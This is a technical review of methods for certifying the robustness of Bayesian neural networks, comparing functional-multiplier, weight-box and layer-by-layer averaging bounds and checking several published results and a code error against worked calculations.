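Berrada and colleagues maximise the mean of some quantity c(y) over the inputs in T, where y is the random output. For robust classification, c is the probability of a wrong class minus that of the true class. If the largest mean is negative for every wrong class, the averaged decision is correct on all of T. The probabilities come from the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each class's score by the sum of all the exponentials.

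An ordinary Lagrange multiplier is a number that sets the penalty for violating a constraint, and any choice of multipliers gives a valid bound on the optimum. Here the constraint is that the values in one layer follow the distribution that the previous layer produces. Each possible value needs its own penalty, so the multiplier becomes a function of those values.

For a BNN with two layers, let s be the first layer's sums. For any functions λ₁ and λ₂,

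max over x in T of E[c(y) | x] ≤ max_x E[λ₁(s) | x] + max_s { E[λ₂(y) | s] − λ₁(s) } + max_y { c(y) − λ₂(y) }.

If we add the means of the three expressions over the network's randomness, both λ functions cancel and only E[c(y) | x] remains. Replacing each mean with a maximum can only increase the total, which proves the bound. The bound splits one problem about the whole network into three smaller ones, each about a single layer.

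To see what the functions do, take y = w₂·ReLU(s), where s = w₁x and x is in [0, 1]. Let w₁ be uniform on [−1, 3] and w₂ uniform on [0.5, 1.5], so both have mean 1. The mean output is largest at x = 1, where it equals 1.125.

- With both functions zero, the bound is the largest possible output, 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, which is what interval arithmetic gives.
- With λ₂(y) = y and λ₁(s) = 0.75s, the three terms are 0.75, 0.75 and 0, and the bound is 1.5.
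- With λ₂(y) = y and λ₁(s) = ReLU(s), the bound is exactly 1.125.

The linear choice loses precision because it uses only the mean of w₁. A weight that equals −1 or 3 with equal probability also has mean 1, and for that weight 1.5 is the correct answer.

Berrada and colleagues prove that when the quantity of interest is a mean, some choice of functions makes the bound exact. In this choice, the last function is c, and each earlier function is the mean of the next, given the values in its own layer. Computing these functions is as hard as the original problem, so in practice they search a simpler class of functions by gradient descent. The maximisations can be approximate during this search, but the final evaluation must be exact or an upper bound.

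Linear functions are the easiest class because the maximisation over a hidden layer splits into one small problem per neuron, each with a closed-form solution. Quadratic and exponential functions also have closed-form means under Gaussian weights and dropout, and these means depend on the spread of the weights, but the functions are harder to maximise. For the output layer, a linear λ combined with the softmax can be maximised exactly by enumerating the cases in which each class score is at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between. Ten classes give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 cases, which a cluster can check in milliseconds, but a hundred classes would give about 5 × 10⁴⁷, too many to enumerate.

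### Staying unsure on unfamiliar inputs

A BNN's predictions should be uncertain for inputs unlike its training data. A detector can therefore flag an image as unfamiliar if no class has a high averaged probability. An attacker might then change the image slightly to give one class a high averaged probability.

Berrada and colleagues measured such detectors by the AUC, the chance that the detector ranks a random familiar image as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50%. Upper bounds on the BNN's confidence under attack give a guaranteed AUC, and an actual attack gives a figure that the true worst case cannot exceed. The tests paired handwritten digits with the EMNIST characters, and CIFAR-10 photographs with those of CIFAR-100:

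| Network | Pixel change | Guaranteed AUC, worst-case weights | Guaranteed AUC, linear λ | AUC under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, Gaussian weights | 0.01 | 55.4% | 65.0% | 86.9% |
| Same | 0.03 | 38.5% | 53.1% | 88.6% |
| Same | 0.05 | 18.9% | 36.1% | 88.8% |
| LeNet, dropout | 0.01 | 0% | 29.8% | 71.6% |
| LeNet, dropout | 0.05 | 0% | 3.1% | 44.0% |
| VGG-64, dropout | 0.001 | 0% | 29.5% | 67.4% |

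LeNet and VGG-64 are convolutional networks with about 0.1 and 0.5 million parameters, respectively. The fully connected network has two hidden layers of 128 neurons each. The paper reports about 2,000 parameters for it, but with 784 input pixels and ten output classes it has 118,282.

The functional multipliers improve every guarantee in the table, but only the guarantees in the first two rows prove that the detector beats guessing. For the fully connected network, the AUC under attack rises with the permitted change, which is odd because a larger permitted change includes all the smaller ones. The attack probably missed the worst changes, so the true worst-case AUC may be lower than 88.8%.

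Richer functions can give much stronger guarantees. In a further test, the weights were fixed and the input noise was random, with known limits on its size and tails. Linear functions guaranteed an AUC of 5.6%. Adding an exponential term at the input layer raised this to 23.2%, which is still below the 50% expected from guessing.

For robust classification, Berrada and colleagues reused digit BNNs from the tests of 2020 and checked the first 500 test images. With one hidden layer and pixel changes of up to 0.025, the certified share rose from 67.0% to 77.2% for 128 neurons and from 60.2% to 74.6% for 512. With two hidden layers and changes of up to 0.001, it rose from 57.0% to 70.0% for 256 neurons in total, from 79.6% to 87.4% for 512, and from 39.4% to 42.4% for 1,024. The extra precision added about 520 seconds to the 17 that linear bounds took.

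### Cutting off the Gaussian tails

The method requires bounded values in every layer, but a Gaussian posterior is unbounded, so Berrada and colleagues truncate each Gaussian at three standard deviations. Dropout needs no truncation because each dropout weight takes only two values.

In *BNN-DP*, Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2023) object that this makes the guarantee "not fully formal". They calculate that the cut keeps only 0.1% of the posterior for a BNN with two hidden layers of 48 neurons. The same calculation gives a fraction of about 10⁻¹³⁹ for the fully connected network in the table.

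The certificate applies to a BNN that draws its weights from truncated Gaussians, so the objection is correct if the deployed BNN draws from the full ones. The developer can make the guarantee cover the deployed system completely by drawing from the truncated Gaussians instead. This is the sensible choice, because cutting a Gaussian at three standard deviations lowers its standard deviation by only about 1.3%, which probably changes the predictions very little.

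The truncated weights also determine how tight the bounds can be, because the limits on each layer's values still come from worst-case propagation through the weight box. Berrada and colleagues say their guarantees depend heavily on these limits.

### Upper bounds from unsafe boxes

In 2023, Wicker and colleagues extended the box method in two directions. Their 2020 algorithm collects safe boxes and adds up their probabilities, which gives a lower bound on P_safe. The new version also collects unsafe boxes, in which every network fails somewhere in T. If the boxes K₁, …, K_M are unsafe and don't overlap, then

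P_safe ≤ 1 − P(K₁) − … − P(K_M).

Proving that a box is unsafe requires a separate check, because a box can fail the safety check without being unsafe. One input in T is enough, perhaps chosen with a gradient attack, if we can prove that every network in the box gives an unsafe output there.

In the two-weight example of Batten and colleagues, outputs above 1 are unsafe. If both weights lie in [1.01, 5], their product is at least 1.02, so the whole box is unsafe. Its mass is about 0.024, which gives P_safe ≤ 0.976. Together with the three safe boxes found earlier, this puts P_safe between 0.699 and 0.976, and the true value is 0.948.

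The 2023 version also has a sound rule for overlapping boxes, the Bonferroni bound, which adds the masses of the boxes and subtracts the mass of every pairwise overlap. The three safe boxes have a total mass of 1.062 and pairwise overlaps totaling 0.400, so the rule certifies 0.662. This is slightly less than the true mass of their union, 0.699, because the rule subtracts the region common to all three boxes one time too many.

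With an upper bound, a user can tell a BNN that is probably unsafe from one that the verifier couldn't handle.

### The weights outside the boxes

For the averaged prediction, the boxes no longer have to be safe. Wicker and colleagues take any boxes J₁, …, J_M that don't overlap, and bound the probability p_c of class c within each one. The weights outside the boxes could do anything, so the lower bound assumes that they give class c a probability of 0 and the upper bound assumes 1. If C is the total mass of the boxes, the averaged probability of class c lies between

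Σ_i P(J_i) · min p_c and Σ_i P(J_i) · max p_c + (1 − C),

where each minimum or maximum is over all inputs in T and all weights in that box.

Suppose that p_c lies between 0.8 and 0.95 in every box. If the boxes hold 90% of the posterior, the average lies between 0.72 and 0.955. If they hold only 60%, the same bounds on p_c put the average between 0.48 and 0.97, a range that includes 0.5 and so cannot decide between two classes.

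The gap between the two bounds is always at least 1 − C, so the boxes must hold more than half of the posterior to certify any classification, however many classes there are. If they hold less, the remaining networks could all assign probability 1 to the same wrong class, giving it the highest average probability.

For regression with Gaussian weights, the formula gives no finite bound. Some of the posterior always lies outside the boxes, and a regression output has no lowest or highest value to assign to the weights there. Wicker and colleagues say that the same bound works with the output itself in place of the class probability, but they report P_safe instead in their own regression tests.

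HMC avoids both problems, because its zero-width boxes cover the whole list of stored networks.

### The published box results

Wicker and colleagues tested the method on Gaussian posteriors from variational inference, with only a few boxes each:

| Data | Network | Boxes and margin | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 1.8 million input regions | 40 BNNs, each with 125 hidden neurons | 5, at 2.5 standard deviations | P_safe above 0.98 in 74.0% of regions and below 0.05 in 20.6% |
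| Concrete strength | 100 hidden neurons | 10, at 2 | P_safe above 0.7 for input changes up to about 0.03, below 0.7 from about 0.06 |
| Power-plant output | 100 hidden neurons | 10, at 2 | The same for about 0.18 and 0.32 |
| Handwritten digits, 1,000 images | 128 hidden neurons | 5, at 2.5 | Averaged probability of the true class above 0.5 for pixel changes up to 0.075, on average |
| Two traffic signs, 250 images | Convolutional, 471,000 parameters | 3, at 3 | 53.8% of images certified for pixel changes up to 2/255 |

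The bounds also covered unfamiliar inputs. Wicker and colleagues report that changing the pixels in pictures of clothing by up to 0.06 could not raise the digit BNN's confidence above 0.4. They also certified that the traffic-sign BNN's confidence stayed below 0.55 on 398 of 400 images of random noise and on 17 of 20 nonsense or foreign signs.

These results can't follow from the method's own formulas. A margin of 2.5 standard deviations captures at most 98.76% of a single weight's posterior mass. The digit network has 101,770 weights and biases, so each box holds at most about 10⁻⁵⁵² of the posterior. Five boxes would miss almost all of it, and the bounds on every class probability would be 0 and 1 to hundreds of decimal places. The collision-avoidance networks are smaller, with about 5,000 parameters by Wicker and colleagues' count, but a box still holds less than 10⁻²⁷ of the posterior.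 The published figures for Gaussian posteriors therefore can't be treated as certified probabilities.

This objection doesn't apply to the HMC posteriors, which Wicker and colleagues also tested on collision avoidance. The bounds on the averaged class probability were 0.11 apart on average and 0.72 at worst, and took 0.073 seconds to compute. They report higher certified robustness for HMC than for variational inference, but the unreliable Gaussian figures make this comparison unreliable too.

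Some smaller errors affect how to read the results. The three groups of collision-avoidance regions add up to about 11,000 more than the stated total. The text also describes the concrete BNN as more robust than the power-plant one, although the concrete BNN tolerates only a sixth as much input change.

The digit and traffic-sign BNNs were trained with the method from *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness* (2021), which builds bounds on the worst input change into the likelihood so that the posterior favours networks that are easier to certify. On traffic signs, this training reduced test accuracy from 98% to 72%, but without it Wicker and colleagues could not certify any images. They accept that the robust version isn't accurate enough to deploy.

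In 2024 the same group reported certificates for BNNs with four hidden layers and more than 16,000 input dimensions. Computing them still required covering most of the posterior with boxes.

### Averaging one layer at a time

Adams and colleagues avoid weight boxes altogether. They start from the last layer and work backwards, averaging over one layer's weights at a time. Let V_K(z) be the mean output when the last hidden layer has the values z. For each earlier layer,

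V_{k−1}(z) = E[V_k(ReLU(Wz + b))],

where the average is over the weights W and biases b between the two layers. The last function in the sequence, V₀(x), is the BNN's averaged output at input x. This works because the weights of different layers are independent in the posterior. Apart from the placement of the ReLU, the V functions are the ones that make the bound of Berrada and colleagues exact. Where Berrada and colleagues search for good approximations, Adams and colleagues bound the V functions directly, above and below, with piecewise linear functions.

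One step goes as follows. Suppose we already have a linear bound on V_k. The mean of a linear function depends only on the mean of its argument, so we need only the mean of each neuron's output. With independent Gaussian weights and known incoming values z, each neuron's sum is Gaussian. Its mean m is linear in z, and its variance r² is the sum of the weight variances times the squared incoming values, plus the variance of the bias. The mean after ReLU is then

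E[ReLU(s)] = m·Φ(m/r) + r·φ(m/r),

where φ is again the standard normal density. This function is convex in z, so any tangent bounds it from below. With a single input, the straight line between the ends of the input interval bounds it from above. With many inputs, Adams and colleagues build the upper bound in two stages, first in terms of m and r and then in terms of z.

Take y = w₂·ReLU(w₁x − 1) with x in [1, 3], and let both weights have mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. Averaging over w₂ simply multiplies the hidden value by 1. The hidden sum has mean x − 1 and standard deviation 0.5x, and the tangent at x = 2 and the line between the ends give

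0.962x − 0.841 ≤ E[y] ≤ 0.933x − 0.733.

The averaged output therefore lies between 0.121 and 2.066 over the whole input interval. Its true range is about 0.200 to 2.064. Interval arithmetic on weights truncated at three standard deviations gives a range of −3.25 to 16.25, because it allows both weights to take their most extreme values at the same time.

In deeper networks, V_k isn't linear and its inputs have no upper limit, so a single linear bound would be very poor. Adams and colleagues therefore divide the possible values of each layer into regions. One region, or a few, should contain nearly all the probability, and the rest cover the tails. Each region gets its own linear bound, weighted by the region's probability.

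The method uses boxes of neuron values instead of boxes of weights. A layer of 128 neurons that receives 784 pixels has 100,480 weights and biases but only 128 sums, so a box of sums can easily hold nearly all the probability even when a box of weights can't. Dividing every neuron's range further would make the number of regions grow exponentially, but Adams and colleagues report that two regions per hidden layer were enough in almost all their tests.

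Two of the paper's printed formulas for a layer's main region are wrong. The region should contain nearly all the probability for every possible incoming vector, so its lower end must be the smallest of the individual lower ends and its upper end the largest of the individual upper ends. The paper instead uses the largest lower end and the smallest upper end. If a neuron's mean can range from 0 to 10 with a standard deviation of 1, these formulas can give an upper end below the lower end.

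The second error is in the tails, where the paper bounds a neuron's mean contribution by m/2 + r/√(2π) for positive m. This bound holds if the tail starts above the neuron's mean, but not in general. With m = 10, r = 1 and a tail that starts at 0, the contribution is about 10 but the bound is 5.4. Replacing m/2 with m fixes the error. The two errors could combine to give an invalid certificate, because a main region that ends too early can leave the neuron's mean in the tail. This is less likely for small input regions like those in the tests, where the means vary little.

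### Tightness and time

Adams and colleagues compared their bounds with those of Berrada and colleagues, not with the weight-box method, which they consider practical only for small networks or narrow posteriors. For regression they used a noisy sine wave with two inputs and Kin8nm, a dataset about a robot arm with eight links. The table gives the width of the certified output interval, averaged over 100 test points, with the rival method's Gaussians cut at three standard deviations:

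| Hidden layers | Input change | Sine, Adams and colleagues | Sine, Berrada and colleagues | Robot arm, Adams and colleagues | Robot arm, Berrada and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 512 neurons | 0.01 | 0.039 | 2.5 | 0.041 | 6.0 |
| 2 of 256 | 0.001 | 0.376 | 92.1 | 0.968 | 2,716 |
| 3 of 256 | 0.0005 | 14.2 | 2,882 | 69.5 | 21,877,545 |

The two methods took similar amounts of time, about 8 seconds each on the sine wave and 13 against 8 seconds on the robot arm. With one hidden layer, the width of the backward method's interval hardly depends on the number of neurons. With three hidden layers of 256 neurons, an input change of 0.0005 gives an interval 69.5 wide on the robot arm, which is too wide to be useful, though the other method's interval is far wider.

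Part of the difference may come from incomplete optimization in the rival method. On the largest robot-arm network, its bounds were 21.9 million wide when the Gaussians were cut at three standard deviations, but about 3.4 million wide when they were cut at five. Cutting at three gives narrower weight intervals, which should not produce wider bounds, so the search for multipliers had probably not converged.

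For classification, the measure is the largest pixel change that provably leaves the averaged decision unchanged, so larger numbers are better. On digits, the backward method certified 0.0131 with one hidden layer of 512 neurons, compared with 0.0073 for the truncated BNN. With three hidden layers of 64 neurons each, it certified 0.0032, compared with 0.0016. On pictures of clothing, it certified 0.0092 with the first architecture, compared with 0.0048, and 0.0015 with the second, compared with 0.0008.

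For small convolutional BNNs, the order reverses. With two convolutional layers on pictures of clothing, the backward method of Adams and colleagues certified 0.00061, and the method of Berrada and colleagues certified 0.00117. With three on CIFAR-10, the figures were 0.00011 and 0.00021. The backward method was faster, taking 3.7 seconds instead of 319 on clothing and 1.8 instead of 201 on CIFAR-10. Its figures also cover the whole posterior, whereas those from the method of Berrada and colleagues cover only the truncated version.

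None of these certificates for convolutional networks would matter for stored images, because the certified changes are smaller than the step between adjacent grey levels, about 0.004.

### What each guarantee means for a user

The methods suit different posteriors and different uses:

| Work | What it bounds | Posterior the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Berrada and colleagues | The averaged prediction | Truncated Gaussian, or dropout |
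| Wicker and colleagues | P_safe and the averaged prediction | Any, but the bounds are useful only if the boxes hold most of it |
| Adams and colleagues | The averaged prediction | The full Gaussian, with independent layers |

A bound on P_safe is appropriate for a device that draws one network and keeps it. A certificate for the averaged decision guarantees that the decision is right at every input in T, but gives no information about how many of the individual networks fail.

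P_safe can be misleading when the property being certified is uncertainty. Suppose that, for an unfamiliar image, half of the networks assign 99% probability to one class and the other half assign 99% to another. The average gives each class about 50%, so the BNN is uncertain, as it should be. But if "safe" means that no class gets more than 60%, every network is unsafe and P_safe is 0. Disagreement between networks is the main way a BNN represents uncertainty about its weights, and only a bound on the average takes it into account.

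However, the certified average is over the whole posterior, while in practice a BNN averages a limited number of draws from it. If the certified probability of the true class is 0.6, Hoeffding's inequality gives at most a 13.5% chance that the average of 100 draws at a given input is 0.5 or lower. With 1,000 draws, this bound falls to about two in a billion. If the certified probability is only 0.51, the bound is 82% even with 1,000 draws, so it guarantees very little.

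These limits assume that the input doesn't depend on the draws. If the BNN draws its networks once and reuses them, an attacker who knows them can search T for an input at which their average fails. It is then better to treat the stored networks as the posterior, as with HMC, so that the verifier and the deployed system average the same networks.

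## The 2024 correction and the problem of many weights

Batten and colleagues were trying to improve the 2020 box method when they reran its tests and found a mistake in the code released with it. They concluded that the method was sound but that the code greatly overstated the final probability.

### The coding error

At the end of a run, the program must compute the total posterior probability of its certified boxes. The correct procedure multiplies the interval probabilities within each box, then adds the results across boxes and corrects for overlaps. The code instead began by merging, for each weight, the intervals from all the certified boxes. It then computed the probability of each merged set and multiplied these probabilities over all the weights.

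Suppose two certified boxes have intervals that don't overlap in any weight, and each interval holds 0.3 of its weight's probability. With n weights, each box has mass 0.3ⁿ, so the correct total is 2 × 0.3ⁿ. The code's formula gives 0.6ⁿ, which is too large by a factor of 2ⁿ⁻¹. With two weights it gives 0.36 instead of 0.18, and with ten weights it is 512 times too large.

The extra probability belongs to networks that the verifier never checked. With two boxes, A and B, the code also counts networks that have one weight from A and another from B. With n weights, there are 2ⁿ ways to choose A or B for each one, and only two of them correspond to certified boxes.

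In the two-weight example, the code's formula gives 1.000, but the true P_safe is 0.948. The output is zero whenever either weight is negative, so the boxes [−6, 0] × [−6, 6] and [−6, 6] × [−6, 0] are both safe, and together they hold 0.75 of the posterior. The merged interval for each weight is [−6, 6], so the formula also counts the quadrant where both weights are positive, which contains all the unsafe networks.

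Batten and colleagues asked two machine-learning experts to review this part of the code without hinting that it might contain an error, and both found the same error. The published description may have contributed to it. The 2020 paper describes the algorithm as merging overlapping boxes "iteratively over each dimension", which, read literally, is what the code does. In the excerpt, the code also scales each interval by the weight's standard deviation, whereas the printed algorithm uses the variance.

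### Published and corrected figures

The formula is correct for a single box, but with thousands of boxes it can return almost 1 however little probability they contain. The collision-avoidance tests of 2020 reported lower bounds between 0.9701 and 0.9999 for a network with four inputs, 512 hidden neurons and nine outputs, which has 7,177 weights and biases. If all 2,000 draws used for one of the 0.9999 results gave certified boxes, and each box extended three standard deviations either side of its draw, the merged interval for a typical weight would extend more than six standard deviations either side of the mean. The code's formula would then give more than 0.9999, although the probabilities of the 2,000 boxes would add up to only about 10⁻¹⁰⁴ on average.

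Batten and colleagues did not rerun the collision-avoidance tests, but they recomputed the bounds for the six networks that classify digits. The 2020 paper claimed useful bounds for BNNs with more than a million parameters, but the corrected average bound for the largest network, which has two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each, is 0.0%. The paper also claimed that its bound for the network with two layers of 512 neurons was within 5% of the estimate from sampled networks. The corrected average bound for that network is 22.0%, although the BNN classifies 82% of the images correctly and each pixel may change by only 0.001.

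A third claim may still hold. The paper reported that, with two layers of 256 neurons, P_safe was above 0.9 for more than half of the images, which is compatible with the corrected average of 72.0%.

The 2020 digit tests used IBP, whereas Batten and colleagues used LBP, tuned the box width by grid search and limited the number of LBP runs per image. LBP usually gives tighter bounds than IBP, so the switch is unlikely to explain the lower figures.

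The 2023 paper by Wicker and colleagues predates the correction. As explained earlier, its figures for Gaussian posteriors don't follow from its own formulas, and the 2020 error doesn't explain them either. For collision avoidance, the paper reports a P_safe above 0.98 from five boxes with a margin of 2.5 standard deviations. Merging the intervals of five random boxes weight by weight leaves, on average, about 0.19% of each weight's probability uncovered. The stated inputs, hidden neurons and outputs imply at least 1,255 weights and biases, so even the faulty formula would give a P_safe of only about 0.09. *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) cites a 2024 Springer version of the 2023 paper, which is worth checking for changes to these figures before quoting them.

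### How wide a box has to be

The corrected values are low because the probability mass of a box is the product of the probabilities for each weight. Batten and colleagues give the example of a BNN with 1,000 weights. A box that extends three standard deviations either side of every mean contains 99.73% of each weight's probability, but less than 8% of the posterior.

The required width grows slowly with the number of weights:

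| Independent weights | Held within 3 standard deviations | Standard deviations needed for 50% | Standard deviations needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.7% | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| 100,000 | about 10⁻¹¹⁷ | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| 1,000,000 | about 10⁻¹¹⁷⁴ | 5.0 | 5.7 |

Widening a box works better than adding more boxes. With 1,000 weights, a network drawn from the posterior has on average 2.7 weights more than three standard deviations from their means. The central box covers only networks with no such weight. Covering networks with exactly one takes a separate box for each weight and direction, which makes 2,000 boxes and adds 18% of the posterior. Covering those with exactly two takes about two million more boxes and adds 25%. Together, the boxes would hold 49% of the posterior, slightly less than a single box that extends 3.4 standard deviations either side of each mean.

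The sampling method also centres its starting boxes on random draws, which makes them worse than a box centred on the mean. In 1,000 dimensions, every draw has many weights far from their means. A box of three standard deviations around a random draw holds only about 10⁻¹⁵ of the posterior on average, compared with 0.067 for the same box around the mean. To hold a given mass on average, a box around a random draw needs a margin √2 times as large as a box around the mean. Starting at the mean would therefore be a simple improvement and would not affect the proof.

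### Why wide boxes fail

A wider box holds more of the posterior, but it also includes networks with more extreme weights. Random weight errors mostly cancel in a neuron's sum, but at the worst corner of a box they all add up. For a neuron with 512 incoming values of 1 and a box extending 5.3 standard deviations either side of the mean, the worst-case change in the sum is about 120 times the typical change. Later layers multiply the resulting wide intervals by weights that are also uncertain.

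Batten and colleagues say that tighter verification can help, which is true when a box is safe but the bounds are too loose to prove it. It can't help if the box contains unsafe networks, which can happen even when almost every drawn network is safe.

Consider a single neuron that adds up 512 weights, each with standard deviation 0.01, and suppose that the sum has mean 1 and must stay at or above 0. The standard deviation of the sum is 0.226, so P_safe is about 0.999995. For a box to be safe, the sum must be nonnegative even when every weight is at its lower end. The weights can therefore fall by at most 1 in total, and the best choice is to let each fall by 1/512, or about 0.2 standard deviations. They can rise without limit. The mass of this box is

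Φ(0.195)⁵¹² ≈ 10⁻¹²².

No safe box holds more than this, so an exact verifier would do no better. If the box must also be symmetric about the mean, the largest possible mass falls to about 10⁻⁴¹⁵.

The safe set here is half of weight space, bounded by a diagonal plane, and a box approximates it very badly. A safe box could hold 99% of the posterior only if each weight's standard deviation were below about 0.0005, a twentieth of the standard deviation in the example. A box certificate for a network that adds up many uncertain weights therefore needs a very narrow posterior or a very large safety margin. Adams and colleagues avoid this difficulty by averaging over the neuron's sum, which has a simple distribution, instead of enclosing its weights in a box.

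### Growing a box until the proof fails

The 2020 method uses the same margin for every image, although some images would allow a much larger box. Batten and colleagues adapt the size to each draw with two algorithms. Pure Iterative Expansion (PIE) works as follows:

1. Draw a weight vector w from the posterior and set j = 1.
2. Use LBP to check the box that extends jλ standard deviations either side of w, where λ is a small step size.
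3. If the box passes, keep it in place of the previous one, increase j by 1 and check again.
4. If it fails, add the last box that passed to the list and make the next draw.

Gradient-guided Iterative Expansion (GIE) also chooses the direction of growth. Suppose the safety condition is a·y ≥ b, where y is the output. The algorithm computes how a·f_w(x) changes with each weight, at the drawn weights and the test input. If increasing a weight makes the output safer, the upper side of its interval grows faster, by a factor of 1 + ρ. If decreasing it makes the output safer, the lower side grows faster instead. If the weight has no effect, as when it feeds a neuron that is switched off, both sides grow faster.

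The gradient is accurate only near the sampled weights, because a large change can switch neurons on or off. It is used only to choose which box to try, and LBP still has to prove every box safe.

In the two-weight example, suppose the draw is (0.5, 0.5) and λ = 0.25. Uniform growth first tries [0.25, 0.75]² and then [0, 1]², and both pass. The next box, [−0.25, 1.25]², contains a network with output 1.56, so it fails. The algorithm keeps [0, 1]², which contains 0.12 of the posterior probability.

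For guided growth, let ρ = 6. Decreasing either weight makes the output smaller and therefore safer, so the lower sides grow seven times as fast as the upper sides. The first box is [−1.25, 0.75]² and the second is [−3, 1]². The second passes because the hidden neuron's value is between 0 and 1, and multiplying it by a weight between −3 and 1 gives at most 1. The third box fails because it would include (1.25, 1.25). The second box has mass 0.840², or about 0.71, slightly more than the combined mass of the three overlapping boxes in the earlier example. The best symmetric box around the mean has mass 0.466.

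Batten and colleagues state that, for the same draws, both algorithms give a bound at least as high as that of the fixed boxes. This is true of uniform growth, which starts from the fixed box, but not always of guided growth, which starts from a larger one. For example, with the draw (−0.5, 0.5) and λ = 1, the fixed box, [−1.5, 0.5] × [−0.5, 1.5], is safe and holds 0.39 of the posterior. The hidden neuron is off at this draw, so neither weight has any effect, and with ρ = 1 the guided algorithm doubles the margin on every side. Its first box includes (1.5, 2.5), where the output is 3.75, so the box fails and the algorithm certifies nothing. Checking the fixed box first would fix this.

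### The results

In the comparison, each method got the same number of LBP runs per image. The table shows the certified lower bound on P_safe, averaged over the test images. In the network names, 2 × 256 means two hidden layers with 256 neurons each.

| Network | Pixel change | Accuracy | Fixed boxes | Uniform growth | Guided growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1 × 128 | 0.025 | 96% | 26.0% | 56.9% | 58.4% |
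| Digits, 1 × 256 | 0.025 | 94% | 22.0% | 50.0% | 51.2% |
| Digits, 1 × 512 | 0.025 | 94% | 10.0% | 35.0% | 37.3% |
| Digits, 2 × 256 | 0.001 | 92% | 72.0% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| Digits, 2 × 512 | 0.001 | 82% | 22.0% | 22.0% | 26.1% |
| Digits, 2 × 1,024 | 0.001 | 68% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Digits, 2 × 50, wider posterior | 0.01 | 96% | 58.6% | 67.3% | 71.8% |
| Digits, 2 × 150, wider posterior | 0.001 | 92% | 49.8% | 54.9% | 56.4% |
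| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0 | 72% | 22.0% | 27.1% | 35.6% |

Growing the boxes more than doubled the bounds for the networks with one hidden layer. The gain was smaller for most of the other networks and zero for the largest. Batten and colleagues say in their abstract that the new bounds are up to 40% tighter, but this doesn't match the table, where the largest gain is 32.4 percentage points and the largest ratio of new bound to old is 3.7.

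On digits, the gradient added little to uniform growth. The difference for the 1 × 128 network is 1.5 percentage points, less than the 2 points that one image would contribute if there were 50 images, as the round accuracy figures suggest. Computing the gradients increased the running time by at most 3.3%, so they are worth using even for a small gain.

The CIFAR-10 network has five convolutional layers with fixed weights, followed by three Bayesian layers. The input is also fixed, so the test concerns only the uncertainty in the last three layers. P_safe is therefore the probability that a drawn network classifies the image correctly. Running a few hundred drawn networks would estimate it accurately without a verifier.

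Most images give a bound close to either 0 or 1. For the 1 × 256 network, Batten and colleagues found a P_safe bound above 99.9% or below 0.1% for 89.1% of the correctly classified images. This happens because the networks have so many weights. The 1 × 128 network has 101,770 weights and biases, so a box extending four standard deviations either side of the mean holds 0.2% of the posterior, rising to about 50% at 4.5 and 99.6% at 5.5. The bound is therefore almost 0 if LBP stops working just below four standard deviations, and almost 1 if it still works just above 5.5. This also explains why uniform growth took eight steps to produce a meaningful bound on the digit networks but reached its maximum within 13.

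Guided growth can make a large difference for an image near this threshold. On one CIFAR-10 image, ρ = 0.2 raised the bound from 36.5% to 97.8%. Extending one side of an interval by 20%, from 4.5 to 5.4 standard deviations, reduces the probability beyond that side about a hundredfold.

### How narrow the posteriors were

The six older digit networks have posterior standard deviations of about 10⁻⁵, so the networks drawn from them are almost identical. For an image with 100 fully bright pixels and the rest black, a typical draw changes a first-layer neuron's weighted sum by about 0.0001. The worst corner of a box extending 5.3 standard deviations either side of the mean weights changes it by only 0.0053. Certifying such a BNN is close to certifying a deterministic network. The low bounds for some of these networks are probably due as much to the input changes and the looseness of LBP as to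 uncertainty in the weights.

Batten and colleagues therefore trained the 2 × 50 and 2 × 150 networks with standard deviations of about 10⁻³, for which the same two changes are about 0.01 and 0.53. The networks with these wider posteriors were about as accurate as the older ones and withstood attacks better. Their accuracy under a gradient attack of up to 0.05 per pixel was 70% and 54%, compared with 0% to 42% for the older networks. Two networks with different layer sizes are too few to attribute this difference to posterior width alone.

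Even a standard deviation of 10⁻³ is narrow for a posterior with a standard normal prior, which Batten and colleagues used. In the usual variational objective, each weight with this standard deviation adds at least 6.4 to the Kullback–Leibler term, so the 42,310 weights and biases of the 2 × 50 network add at least 271,000. A network that gives all ten digits equal probability has a total loss of about 138,000 on the 60,000 training images, and only its last layer needs narrow weights. It would therefore score better on the full objective than the trained posterior. The training probably stopped well before the optimum or gave the Kullback–Leibler term less weight. Neither affects the proof, but both weaken the case for interpreting the certified probability as a measure of the uncertainty that remains given the data.

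Batten and colleagues also compared their bounds with estimates from 50 sampled networks per image. For most of the Bayesian networks, a gap remained between the certified bound and the estimate. The gap to the true P_safe could be larger, because they checked each sampled network with IBP, which fails to verify some safe networks. For a single image, an estimate from 50 samples is accurate only to within about 0.19 at 95% confidence.

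### Training a BNN that is easier to certify

The verifier's task also depends on how the BNN was trained. *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness* changes the likelihood. In the usual version, a weight vector scores well if its network gives the correct class a high probability at each training image. The robust version also counts the lowest probability that the network gives this class anywhere within a distance η of the image:

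robust likelihood = λ · p(correct class at the image) + (1 − λ) · p(correct class at the worst nearby input).

Here λ is a mixing weight. The digit experiments set λ to 0.25 and η to 0.1. A network that gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 at the image but only 0.5 at the worst nearby input scores 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6.

Finding the worst input exactly is too hard, so training uses IBP to get a lower bound on the probability of the correct class at that input. The bound combines the lowest possible score of the correct class with the highest possible scores of the others. Each training step draws one weight vector, so IBP runs as usual, with fixed weights. The bound is differentiable, so the same change works for variational inference and HMC.

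For certification, the paper draws N networks from the trained posterior and uses their average output as the prediction. It runs IBP on each network, averages the bounds across networks, and certifies the image if the correct class's lower bound exceeds every other class's upper bound. The number of weights is not a problem here because each network's weights are fixed. The guarantee covers only these N networks. If the system draws new networks for each prediction, the paper recommends a statistical bound such as Chernoff's.

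On digits, with one hidden layer of 512 neurons and pixel changes of up to 0.1, the best posterior had a certified accuracy of about 75%. It was produced by SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to weight vectors that the network passes through during training. Certified accuracy was zero after standard training. It was also zero when training used a gradient attack in place of the IBP bound, although the BNNs trained this way still classified about 80% of the images correctly under attack.

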